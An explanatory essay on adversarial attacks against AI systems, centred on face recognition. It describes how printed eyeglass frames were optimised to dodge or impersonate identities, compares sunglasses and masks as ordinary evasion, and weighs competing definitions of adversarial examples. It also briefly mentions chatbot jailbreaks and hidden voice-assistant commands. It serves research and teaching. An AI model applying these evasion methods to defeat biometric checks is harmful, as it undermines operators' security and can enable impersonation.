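# Adversarial attacks and ordinary evasion of AI systems: where the line falls

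## How face recognition works and what sunglasses do to it

An adversarial attack on an AI system is an attempt to make the system err by giving it an input designed for that purpose. The textbook example is a photograph with changes too slight for a person to notice that make an image classifier put it in the wrong category. People also get past AI systems without designing anything, when they pull down a hat, misspell a word that a filter looks for, or happen to stand in bad light. Some mean to get past the system and others don't know it is there, but the resulting error can look the same. Someone then has to decide whether the system was attacked or just made a mistake, and the answer affects what the organisation running it (the operator) investigates, reports and fixes.

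Face recognition is a good test case for distinguishing ordinary evasion from adversarial attacks, because eyewear can be used for both. Sunglasses can defeat a face recognition system by accident or on purpose, and researchers have printed eyeglass frames with patterns computed to fool one.

### From a photograph to a score

In face recognition software, a detector first finds the face in the image and locates landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, so that the software can crop and straighten the face. A neural network then converts the cropped face into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. Developers train the network on very large sets of labelled photographs until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. The individual numbers do not correspond to features that a person could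 name, such as the width of the nose.

To compare two faces, the software computes a similarity score from their embeddings, usually the cosine of the angle between them. This is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths as vectors, and it ranges from −1 to 1. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) reports scores from ArcFace, a widely used network whose embeddings have 512 numbers. Clear frontal pictures of the same person, taken in different surroundings and light, scored 0.71 on average. Pictures of different people of the same sex and race scored 0.04.

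The operator then picks a threshold, and the software declares a match when the score reaches it. The software can make a false match, which treats two people as the same person, or a false non-match, which fails to match a person to their own record. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. On Cooper and Farid's figures, a threshold of roughly 0.23 would let through one false match per hundred comparisons of different people, and one of roughly 0.4 would let through one per million. The higher threshold hardly affects the matching of clear photographs, but it makes degraded ones harder to match. When Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT and Gemini fill in the faces behind US senators' medical masks, 8.1% of the results failed to match the senator's portrait at the lower threshold and 52.3% at the higher one.

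A one-to-one check compares a face with a single record, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. A one-to-many search compares it with a gallery of records. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021), which runs large public tests of this software, distinguishes two uses of one-to-many searches. In investigation, the threshold is zero and the software returns the nearest candidates, however poor, for a human examiner to review. In identification, the threshold is higher and the software returns only candidates that clear it.

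Searching a larger gallery makes a false match more likely. With a false match rate of one in a million and a million strangers on file, a single search has about a 63% chance of producing at least one false match, if the comparisons are independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition misidentification, as of March 2026. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police detained her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the surveillance footage showed a suspect who was not pregnant.

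Suppose an office door opens when a face scores at least 0.40 against an employee's record. The numbers are invented, and every row shows the same employee.

| What the camera sees | Score | Result at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare face, good light | 0.72 | Match |
| Ordinary sunglasses, good light | 0.45 | Match |
| Ordinary sunglasses, poor light | 0.35 | No match |
| Frames with a computed pattern | 0.20 | No match |

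Two of the four attempts end in a false non-match, and nobody could tell from the scores which of them involved a deliberate design. A turned head or a blurred frame could lower the score for ordinary sunglasses to 0.20 as well, and a badly printed pattern might only lower its wearer's score to 0.35. The result also depends on the threshold the operator chooses. At 0.50, ordinary sunglasses cause a false non-match even in good light, and at 0.30 the wearer matches in both lighting conditions.

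### The printed frames of 2016

The computed pattern in the last row has a real precedent in *Accessorize to a Crime*, in which Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) set out to fool face recognition with something a person could wear without attracting attention. Until then, most work on adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err) had assumed that the attacker could edit the digital image directly, which a person walking past a camera cannot do. Simply printing the edits would not work either, because the errors introduced by printing are much larger than the edits themselves. When the researchers altered whole faces digitally, the changes that fooled the network averaged 1.7 units of colour per pixel, while printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 units.

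So they confined the changes to a pair of thick-rimmed frames, which covered about 6.5% of the image, and let the colours there vary as much as needed. The procedure started with frames of one solid colour, drawn digitally onto photographs of the wearer. From the network's internal parameters the researchers could calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the output. They nudged every pixel of the frames in the useful direction, recalculated, and repeated this up to 300 times. For impersonation, meaning getting a system to accept one person as another, the full problem was to find the pattern r that minimises

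Σ loss(x + r, target) + 0.15 · TV(r) + 0.25 · NPS(r)

where the sum runs over a set of photographs x of the wearer. The loss is low when the network assigns the altered photograph to the target. TV, total variation, penalises abrupt jumps of colour between neighbouring pixels, which cameras capture badly. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer cannot produce. Using many photographs, and shifting and tilting the frames slightly at each step, kept the pattern from depending on one exact pose. For evasion, which for faces means not being recognised as oneself and which Sharif and colleagues call dodging, the loss term changes: the procedure pushes the photographs away from the wearer's own identity and does not care where they end up.

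The computation took about four and a half hours on a laptop. The researchers printed each pair on glossy paper for about 22 cents and stuck it onto real glasses.

Unlike the office door above, the systems they fooled were closed-set classifiers. Each network had a fixed list of people and gave every person on the list a probability. The largest covered 2,622 celebrities. The researchers retrained two smaller versions, for ten and for 143 people, to include three of themselves. In purely digital tests, the frames succeeded every time, except in impersonation against the largest network, where they succeeded in 91.67% of attempts. The three researchers then wore the glasses. The percentages below are shares of the photographs taken of each wearer, with the impersonation target in brackets.

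| Wearer | Evasion, 10 people | Evasion, 143 people | Impersonation, 10 people | Impersonation, 143 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 80% | 100% | 16.13% (Clive Owen) | 100% (Carson Daly) |
| Second author | 97.22% | 100% | 88% (the first author) | 16.22% (Colin Powell) |
| Third author | 100% | 100% | 87.87% (Milla Jovovich) | 100% (John Malkovich) |

Evasion was clearly easier than impersonation, since any wrong answer will do. Success at impersonation depended heavily on who was imitating whom, and it became harder when the researchers added a threshold, as a real operator might. The Jovovich rate fell to 48.48%, and the Owen and Powell impersonations stopped working, though Malkovich and Daly stayed at 100%. The first author achieved the 80% in the first row only with larger frames, which covered 10% of the image. With the standard frames, none of his photographs fooled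 the ten-person network. He was the only person in its training set who wore glasses, and the researchers suspect that it had learned to associate glasses with him.

These striking numbers come from a small experiment under favourable conditions. Three wearers kept neutral expressions at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without exterior windows, and the attack used full access to the network's internals. The results were compared with those for bare faces. Sharif and colleagues report no session in which the three wore the same frames in a plain colour, so the physical tests cannot separate the effect of the computed pattern from that of wearing bulky glasses. Another of their results suggests that the pattern is sometimes unnecessary. They digitally added glasses in random colours to photographs and tested them on Face++, a commercial service whose internals they could not see.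 For several images that was enough for evasion, and they turned to impersonation as the more interesting problem. Still working digitally, they achieved impersonation for all four pairs of people they tried, with an average of between 25 and 134 queries per pair.

The researchers considered deniability one of the method's strengths. A person protecting her privacy could plausibly claim that a recognition failure was "due to error or chance rather than deliberate subterfuge". That claim is plausible only because ordinary glasses sometimes cause such failures.

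The same group's *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018) moved past the hand-tuned method by using a neural network to generate frames that resemble real eyewear. According to *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022), even in the worst attempt with generated glasses, the software mistook the wearer for someone else in 81% of the video's frames. The range of disguises has since grown to include stickers, medical masks and three-dimensional patterns, which are listed alongside glasses in *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to keep a face from being recognised.

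### What ordinary sunglasses and masks still cost

Face recognition has improved a great deal since 2016 and is now very accurate in good conditions. The trade news site Biometric Update reported that in NIST's one-to-one results of early 2026, an algorithm ranked 112th out of more than 350 missed only 1.08% of pairs of border photographs of the same person, at a threshold that allows one false match in a million.

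NIST treats sunglasses as a defect in the photograph. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2025) tests how well software can detect them, along with blur, bad exposure and a face turned to one side. This helps a passport office, which can ask for another picture, but someone running a shop camera can't do that. The report does not measure how many matches sunglasses prevent.

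In July 2020, NIST reported error rates between 5% and 50% for even the best of 89 commercial algorithms when it digitally added masks to faces. The effect varied widely between algorithms. With a mask of medium coverage, slides from NIST (2020) show failures rising from 0.4% to 2.4% for one algorithm and from 1% to 43% for another. NIST soon found "demonstrable progress" among algorithms created after the pandemic began, although Biometric Update noted that some of the new ones still failed on 10% to 40% of masked faces. People were wearing masks for their health, not to attack the software, but software built for bare faces still failed on many of them.

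The most careful measurement of how sunglasses affect face recognition comes from *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used a phone app to add dark sunglasses to 15,088 high-quality portraits, then searched for the people in a gallery of pictures without sunglasses. The sunglasses lowered similarity scores between pictures of the same person by more than two and a half standard deviations. Pictures without sunglasses had to be heavily blurred or shrunk to 37 by 37 pixels for a comparable effect, whereas a person would probably still call the sunglasses picture a good one.

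The lower scores alone rarely changed the search result. With bare faces, the correct person always came first. With sunglasses, one of the two networks tested put the wrong person first in 0.5% of searches for women, and there were no such errors for men or with the other network. Sunglasses and blur together raised the error rate to between 3.7% and 4.5% for women and between 0.9% and 1.6% for men. The galleries held only 575 people each, and errors increase with gallery size. The app's digital sunglasses may also have understated the effect, because real sunglasses lowered the scores more in a side test on an older set of photographs.

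Some of this loss is unavoidable because dark lenses hide the eyes, but some comes from the training data. Tian and colleagues estimate that fewer than 4% of the pictures in a standard training set of four million show dark sunglasses. When they trained networks on a smaller set and raised that share from zero to 23%, the error rate for women in sunglasses fell by about 43%, and the errors for men disappeared. The same sunglasses can therefore defeat one system and not another, depending on which pictures the developers collected.

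*Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification* (Pararajasingham, 2026) tested real sunglasses and masks in one-to-one comparisons. It measured AUC, here the chance that a random pair of pictures of the same person scores higher than a random pair of different people. With a standard matcher released in 2021, AUC was 0.999 for bare faces, 0.944 for sunglasses and 0.940 for masks. The different-person pair therefore scored higher about once in 1,100 times for bare faces and about once in 18 for sunglasses. In 48 of the 6,648 sunglasses comparisons, the software failed before it could compute a score, apparently because the detector found no usable face. This never happened with bare faces. The test covered only 24 people in sunglasses and nine in masks, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but their direction agrees with Tian and colleagues' results.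 Neither study involved anyone trying to fool a system.

Both studies used openly available networks, so it is less clear how today's best commercial products would do on the same pictures. It seems safe to say that plain sunglasses alone rarely defeat a good system, but do so noticeably more often when the picture is already poor, as many security camera pictures are.

### Five people in glasses

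Five cases cover most of the ways in which glasses and a face recognition system can meet.

- A wears sunglasses against the sun.
- B wears ordinary sunglasses so that a shop's cameras will not recognise B.
- C, whom a casino has banned, wears ordinary sunglasses to get in unrecognised.
- D, a protester, wears frames with a computed pattern to avoid identification.
- E wears frames with a computed pattern so that a company's door will admit E as one of its employees.

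All of them are plausible. B might have read about Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain that used face recognition to look for alleged serial shoplifters. According to the Federation of American Scientists, staff confronted customers because of false matches and searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators later barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports a NIST test of software that detects presentation attacks, the biometric standards' term for showing a sensor something in order to interfere with the system. Its example of evasion is a person entering a casino, as in C's case, and its example of impersonation is fraudulent access to a bank account, which is close to what E does at the door. Sharif and colleagues mention D's motive when they write that "benign individuals"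 could use dodging to protect their privacy.

The cases work best in pairs. A and B differ in intent: they can wear the same model of sunglasses past the same camera and leave the same picture behind, but only B wants the recognition to fail. Between B and C the intent to go unrecognised stays the same and entitlement changes, because B may shop there and C may not enter the casino. B and D differ in technique. Both want to be left alone, and while B relies on whatever an ordinary pair of lenses happens to hide, D's frames exist to exploit a particular weakness in the software. (D is also at a protest and not in a shop, which may matter for other reasons.)

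D and E wear the same kind of frames for different goals. D needs a false non-match, so any score below the threshold will do. E needs a false match, which means scoring above the threshold against one particular employee's record. Going by the 2016 results, that is much harder to get by luck. The comparison is imperfect because E, like C, has no right to go in.

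## What makes an input an adversarial example

No definition of "adversarial example" is generally accepted, as Goodfellow (2018) acknowledges in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. He recalls coining the term while helping to write the paper that introduced it in 2013, and says its usage has since drifted. At least four definitions are in use, and they differ on how small the change must be, whether someone must have intended to cause the error, and who decides that it was an error. Whether the five people in glasses count as adversarial examples depends on which definition an operator picks.

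### A small change that flips a correct answer

The oldest definition comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every image classifier and picture they tried, they found a barely visible change that produced a wrong answer, although they had expected such slight changes to make no difference. They got AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, to label a set of unrelated pictures as ostriches, with changes averaging less than two steps on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale.

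Their method picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change that would produce it. The version that later became standard fixes the size of the change and searches for the most damaging one:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and y is its correct label. The perturbation δ (delta) is a list of amounts to add to the pixels. L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's output moves away from the correct label, so maximising it makes the model as wrong as possible. ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation, and ε (epsilon) is the largest size allowed. If the model gives x + δ any label other than y, x + δ is an adversarial example. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) sets out the same formula.

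Researchers usually measure the size of a change by the largest change to any single pixel, and a typical limit is 8 steps out of 255. Sunglasses far exceed it. If a patch of skin beside A's eye has a brightness of 170 and a dark lens lowers it to 30, the change is 140 steps, more than 17 times the limit, and the lenses affect every pixel they cover. B and C exceed the limit in the same way. D and E exceed it too, because the 2016 researchers let the colours on the printed frames vary as much as they needed to. A definition that requires changes to stay within this limit therefore leaves out one of the first physical attacks on face recognition, which makes it too narrow for anyone running a camera.

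The definition would include the frames if it counted how many pixels change and ignored by how much, because the frames covered only a small part of the image. But a plain pair of the same shape covers exactly as much, so the definition would wrongly include A along with D and E.

The formula does capture the search. Szegedy and colleagues compared computed changes with random noise on pictures of handwritten digits. Computed changes with a standard deviation of 0.06 (on a scale where black to white is 1) made a simple network wrong every time. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the network still got about half of them right. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to how much it reduces the network's accuracy. A's sunglasses are more like the noise, because they are a large change that nobody aimed at the network, although they do happen to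 cover the eyes.

The formula also needs an original image x, but when A walks past a camera in sunglasses, there is only a hypothetical one, the bare-faced picture that the camera might have taken. Even when both images exist, it may be unclear which is the original. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out that if two neighbouring inputs get different answers, each is a small change away from the other, and asks whether the original should then count as adversarial relative to its neighbour. The paper keeps the definition anyway, as the most intuitive and widely accepted one.

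### An input that an attacker designed

As early as 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy included intention in their description of adversarial examples, writing of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which Goodfellow co-wrote, no longer specified that the change be small. It defined adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Gilmer, Adams and colleagues adopted this definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) and concluded that the input itself need not be special in any way, as long as an adversary supplied it.

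A is clearly out, since A only wanted less glare. E is clearly in. The other three depend on what "designed" and "attacker" mean.

Goodfellow's own example suggests a broad reading of "designed". He photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a leading vision model returned a single tag, "material". The apple and the bag were ordinary, and nobody computed anything. He counts the picture as an adversarial example because he went looking for a strange setting that would fool the model. By that standard, B and C also designed their inputs, because they searched through ordinary things a person can wear and chose one they expected to make the software fail. If designing means making something new for the purpose, only D and E designed their inputs.

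The term "attacker" is harder to apply. Gilmer and colleagues equate an attacker's success with causing a labelling error, so anyone who wants the error is an attacker, including B and D. But elsewhere in the same paper they describe adversarial examples as inputs "intended to cause harm", and it is not obvious whom B would harm by buying shampoo without being recognised. The definition settles A and E, but whether it covers the people in between depends on what one counts as an attack.

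The definition also covers attempts that fail, as Goodfellow wanted. If only successful attempts counted, a model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and researchers could not use it to compare defences. So if E stands at the office door in patterned frames and the door stays shut, the camera has still received an adversarial example. If the system fails to recognise an employee in ordinary sunglasses, it has made a mistake, but the input was not an adversarial example.

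### An input that a person would get right

Many people's first idea of an adversarial example is a picture that fools the machine and would not fool them. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) separates three formal versions of this idea. Write f for the model's label and c for the true label, which might come from a human judge. When someone changes x into x′, the result could count as adversarial because:

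- the model's answer has changed, f(x′) ≠ f(x);
- the model's answer no longer fits the original, f(x′) ≠ c(x);
- the model's answer is wrong for the new input, f(x′) ≠ c(x′).

These conditions nearly always give the same result for a tiny change to a picture the model had classified correctly, because the true label stays the same. They give different results when the change is large. If someone draws over a 3 until it is plainly an 8 and the model answers "8", the answer has changed and no longer fits the original picture, but it is correct. Only the third condition, which compares the model's answer with the true label of the new picture, rules this out as an attack.

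For faces, it matters whether the correct label comes from a person looking at the picture or from who is actually in it. If E swaps the frames for a prosthetic mask good enough to convince both the software and a guard, the model and the human judge agree. A definition based on their disagreement would therefore not count the mask as an adversarial example, even though both have mistaken a stranger for an employee. Goodfellow rejects human perception as the standard for this sort of reason. People fall for optical illusions, and ideally a machine would be harder to fool than a person. He measures error against correct behaviour and treats human labels as an approximation to it.

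Whether an input qualifies also depends on who judges it. A friend would recognize A in sunglasses, but a guard comparing A with one small passport photograph might not. Using A's actual identity as the standard, rather than a person's judgment, removes that problem. But then every false non-match counts as an adversarial example, including those caused by bad light, so the definition no longer separates adversarial examples from other errors.

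### The definition in NIST's glossary

An operator who wants an official definition would probably turn to NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" in a model at deployment time. A testing sample is an input the model receives after training. The definition does not depend on intent or the size of the modification. Unlike Goodfellow's, it does require success, so E's failed attempt at the door would not count.

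Vassilev and colleagues surely don't mean their entry to cover A, but read literally it does, because sunglasses modify what the camera records and, if the match then fails, have induced a misclassification. Their main text introduces adversarial examples as what an adversary tries to generate in an evasion attack, "often with only minimal perturbation", and their summary excludes failures outside adversarial use, such as plain inaccuracy, from the document's scope. They cite the printed eyeglass frames among the first attacks carried out in the physical world. But the main text also contains a slip. It describes adversarial examples as samples whose label the attacker can change to any class they choose, which fits E but leaves out D, who doesn't care whom the software takes D for. A few pages later, the same document accepts attacks that aim at any wrong answer.

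If someone copies the glossary entry into an incident policy without the pages around it, A will count as an attacker under that policy.

The table applies each definition to the five cases, on the assumption that the software makes an error in all of them.

| Case | Small change | Designed by an attacker | Person would get it right | NIST glossary, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sun | No | No | Yes | Yes |
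| B, shop | No | If choosing is designing and B is an attacker | Yes | Yes |
| C, casino | No | If choosing is designing | Yes | Yes |
| D, protest | No | If D is an attacker | Yes | Yes |
| E, office door | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The only differences among the five are in the column about design. An operator who wants a definition that separates A from E seems to need to include intent, or something that serves the same purpose.

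### One calculation, two uses

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagrees and wants a definition that is objective and "independent of the agent's intentions". He starts from the problem that the same calculation can produce either an attack or something innocent.

A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have had to be different for a model to decide otherwise. Freiesleben imagines a woman, P, whose bank turns down her loan application by algorithm. She asks why, and the bank answers that with €5,000 more salary a year and one outstanding loan fewer, she would have got the money. To find such an answer, software looks for an alternative application x′ that minimises

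d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y)

where x is her real application, f(x′) is the model's decision on the alternative, and y is now the decision she wants. The first distance, d, keeps the alternative close to the real application. The second, d′, pulls the decision towards approval, and λ sets the balance between them. Nothing in the formula is specific to explanations. The same search might find that P would have been approved with two more pets, and if the bank doesn't check pets, she can type them in. That is an attack, and P can find it with the mathematics that produced the explanation.

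Some researchers concluded that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are the same thing. Wachter and colleagues, who brought counterfactual explanations into machine learning in 2017, described an adversarial example as a counterfactual by another name. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, also hold that the two are formally equivalent, but say they differ in meaning, because people can make sense of "€5,000 more salary" but not of a list of pixel changes. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when popular methods for the two tasks are equivalent, and limits on how much their solutions can differ when they are not.

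Freiesleben's objection is neat. Imagine a classifier of handwritten digits that is always right. One can still ask it for counterfactuals, and for a picture of a 3 it will yield a similar-looking 9, correctly labelled as a 9. But nobody can fool it, so it has no adversarial examples. The two therefore cannot be the same thing. He concludes that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may or may not be. (He adds a smaller difference: a counterfactual has to be the closest alternative there is, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough.)

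This shows that the concepts differ, but requiring misclassification does not pick out the same cases as requiring intent. In the example of P and her pets, if the bank was right to refuse her, the approval she gets by lying is an error and her application is an adversarial example. If the refusal was the mistake, the lie produces the correct decision, so on Freiesleben's definition there is no adversarial example, even though she has deceived the bank in exactly the same way. In the sunglasses cases, misclassification does not distinguish A from B, because the software is equally wrong about both. The definition also still relies on intent, because Freiesleben lets what counts as "close enough" depend on how close the attacker requires the input to be, and A has no such requirement.

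The same kind of altered input can be used to diagnose a system or to attack it. Freiesleben describes a postal service that pays €5 for every item its digit reader misroutes. An engineer there might generate altered digits to find out what the digit reader relies on, and a fraudster might print similar ones on parcels. Likewise, the company behind E's door could compute a pattern for eyeglass frames to learn which parts of a face its network depends on, and that pattern would become part of an attack when E wore it to the door.

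### What real attackers are free to do

By 2018, most papers on defending against adversarial examples used the small-change formula, and many justified it on security grounds. Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues took that justification seriously and asked what kind of attacker would be bound by such a limit. They found that well over fifty recent papers used roughly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly drawn input and may change it by no more than ε.

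They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit, which they call the action space, and looked for a real example of each.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, altered so that no person can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
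| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | Banned people slipping past cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain content or function | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The boxing stream shows how little stealth can matter. The pirate has to get a particular fight past software that looks for copyrighted video. The fight must remain watchable, but the viewers want the stream to get through and will tolerate heavy cropping or a camera pointed at a television. A spammer doesn't start from an existing message and can write anything that delivers the advertisement. Malware has to keep working, but how it looks to a person doesn't matter. Gilmer and colleagues also considered an example of non-suspicious inputs, in which a voice assistant obeys a command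 hidden in a television advertisement, though they admit that this is only interesting if someone is in the room and the device doesn't answer aloud.

Their face recognition example is nearly C's case. A group of people banned from a site need to get one member in. Cameras search for their faces, while guards who don't know the faces make sure that everyone's is visible. Any disguise will do as long as the result looks like a real person with a mostly uncovered face. Large dark glasses may be a poor choice because they draw the guards' attention. Without the guards, the attack would be unconstrained, and C could wear a balaclava.

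They looked for a real product, service or system where an attacker would need an indistinguishable perturbation, and could not find a compelling case. Subtlety often helps because it may delay discovery or give the attacker plausible deniability, which the makers of the printed frames also had in mind. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can nearly always make a visible one or start from a different input. They add that ε is a poor measure of invisibility. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is a large change by the usual measures, yet hardly anyone will notice it.

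They then examined the scenarios that papers used as motivation. The most common was a stop sign subtly altered to make a self-driving car misread it. This takes skill and effort, and it may not work on the system in a real car. An attacker who wants a crash could cover the sign with a bag or a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over needs no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Signs also blow down, so the car has to cope with missing ones anyway. A driver avoiding traffic cameras would similarly do better with a spray or cover that also defeats human reviewers than with a number plate designed to fool only the software.

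Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about the printed frames of 2016. An intruder at a guarded checkpoint has to get past the guard as well as the camera, and the guard may compare the intruder with the picture that the system has just matched. Glasses that fool only the software are little use against such a guard, and the intruder would prefer a high-quality prosthetic disguise that fools both. Gilmer and colleagues add that if the guard doesn't bother to compare, the intruder needs only to avoid looking suspicious. The argument is convincing for a guarded checkpoint, but the door in E's case opens by itself. Cheap printed frames might well appeal to E more than a prosthetic likeness of a particular employee, if E can get them to work, but E still has no reason to keep the perturbation small.

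Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether protection against small changes carries over to larger ones. For handwritten digits, the best defence of the time had withstood every attack that stayed within its limit on the size of the change. When they altered only the background, the defended network got every picture wrong. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six tries and without access to its internals. B's sunglasses are more like that line than like a computed pattern.

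An attacker can sometimes succeed without changing an input. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, someone submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences against small perturbations make this easier because they reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. In one comparison of two defences, the better one was worth using only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers who stayed within the formula's limits, and the other was never the best choice, however common attacks were.

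### Why researchers still study small changes

Goodfellow co-wrote this critique but continued to defend the formula as a tool for basic research. Testing a model on an unfamiliar image requires knowing the correct label, and paying people to label millions of altered images is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, the original label still applies and nobody has to check it. On this account, the change is kept small to preserve the label, not to escape human notice. Goodfellow would like ε, the limit on the change, to be as large as possible while keeping the label valid. He calls the resulting setup a toy game with little bearing on most practical security.

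Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give further reasons to study adversarial examples even when there is no attacker. Searching for a model's worst error can reveal failures that random testing would miss. If a system fails once in a billion times, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. The search also exposes a difference between machines and people, since a change that hardly bothers a person can reduce an otherwise excellent model to guessing. They accept that considering only small changes gives a "highly limited" picture of real threats, but argue that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too.

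That last step is sound, because someone who may submit anything may also submit a slightly altered image. It justifies using the formula as a test that a secure model should pass, but it gives no reason to call something an attack because the change is small, or to say that C's act isn't an attack because C's sunglasses are big.

Later work has mostly accepted this division. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite Gilmer and colleagues for the view that resisting small perturbations is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. They also report that this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. The formula is still used despite the criticism, often with intent restored as a condition. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, for example, describes adversarial examples as inputs that have been deliberately perturbed but kept close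 to the original.

The small-change definition fits language models even less well. Rando and colleagues explain that the limit made sense for images because the right answer depends on the input. Replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog changes the right answer, so it doesn't show that the model made a mistake, and researchers therefore had to keep the altered picture close to the original. That reason doesn't apply when a developer never wants a chatbot to produce a certain kind of harmful text, and researchers almost always let the attacker type anything. Without the limit, however, some successful prompts are trivial. For example, a user can get the forbidden text by pasting in a harmful passage they already have and asking the model to repeat it.

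## Whether the input alone can show an attack

A, B and C can all produce the same picture, so an operator couldn't tell from it which of them meant to go unrecognised. Somebody computed the patterns on D's and E's frames, and the computation might have left a trace that software could find. Researchers have looked for such traces for about ten years and have mostly found that designed errors are hard to separate from the errors a model makes anyway.

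### How close the nearest error is

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples should be expected if a model makes some mistakes on noisy pictures. Their geometric argument treats a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which is a list of 150,528 numbers, as a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Adding Gaussian noise shifts each number by a separate random amount, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Suppose the model gets the original picture right but gets a share μ of its noisy copies wrong. The question is then how far the original is from the nearest error.

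The answer is simple if the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, like a wall. Let d be the distance to the wall, u an arrow of length 1 pointing straight at it, and z the noise. A noisy copy ends up beyond the wall when u·z, the part of the noise that points at the wall, exceeds d. This part is a weighted sum of independent bell-curve amounts, and the squares of the weights add up to 1, so it also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Therefore

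μ = P(u·z > d) = Φ(−d/σ), which gives d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, and the nearest error lies at a distance of 0.23.

That distance doesn't depend on how many numbers the picture contains, but the length of the noise does. Each of the n numbers adds σ² on average to the squared length, so the noise typically has length σ√n.

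| Numbers in the input | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the nearest error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.7 |
| 3,072 | 5.54 | 0.23 | 24 |
| 150,528 | 38.8 | 0.23 | 167 |

The first two rows are Ford and colleagues' own examples, and the last applies the formula to the larger picture. In that picture, a designed change can cause an error while being about 167 times shorter than typical noise. Noise has to be so long to cause errors because, in that many dimensions, nearly all of it runs parallel to the wall. An attacker who can calculate the direction of the wall can aim the whole change at it. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the picture, alters each number by about 0.0006 on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, and nobody would see the difference.

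An operator who had both the original and the submitted picture could use the length of the change as evidence. Random noise of length 0.23 would almost never cause an error, so if a change that short does cause one, it probably isn't random noise. But it need not come from an attacker. One of Ford and colleagues' classifiers got 57% of a set of very noisy pictures right, but only 10% of the versions saved as JPEG files, although people can hardly see the difference. It mistook one compressed photograph of a space shuttle for a submarine.

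Ford and colleagues mapped slices of the space around a photograph and found that errors from random noise and errors from deliberate search lay in the same connected region. In those slices, the designed error differed only in being closer to the original photograph. The operator of a camera has only one picture and can't measure that distance without the original.

### What a flat boundary leaves out

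The wall is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that all the errors lay outside a sphere of radius 38.96 around the original picture. Noise would still cause errors about 1% of the time, because it is occasionally longer than 38.96, but no designed error could be closer than that. An error rate alone therefore doesn't prove that a clean picture has an error close to it.

Real networks behave much more like the wall. Ford and colleagues searched for the nearest error around test pictures in several image classifiers, and for most pictures the distance was close to the formula's prediction. The largest deviations came from a network trained to resist small changes, where the errors were farther away than predicted. A network for handwritten digits did not fit the pattern at all, since it resisted small changes but did no better on noise. The prediction can also be well off for a single picture.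 For a photograph of a panda, the formula predicted the nearest "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246 and a search found one at 0.189, but another search, which accepted any wrong label, found an error at 0.024.

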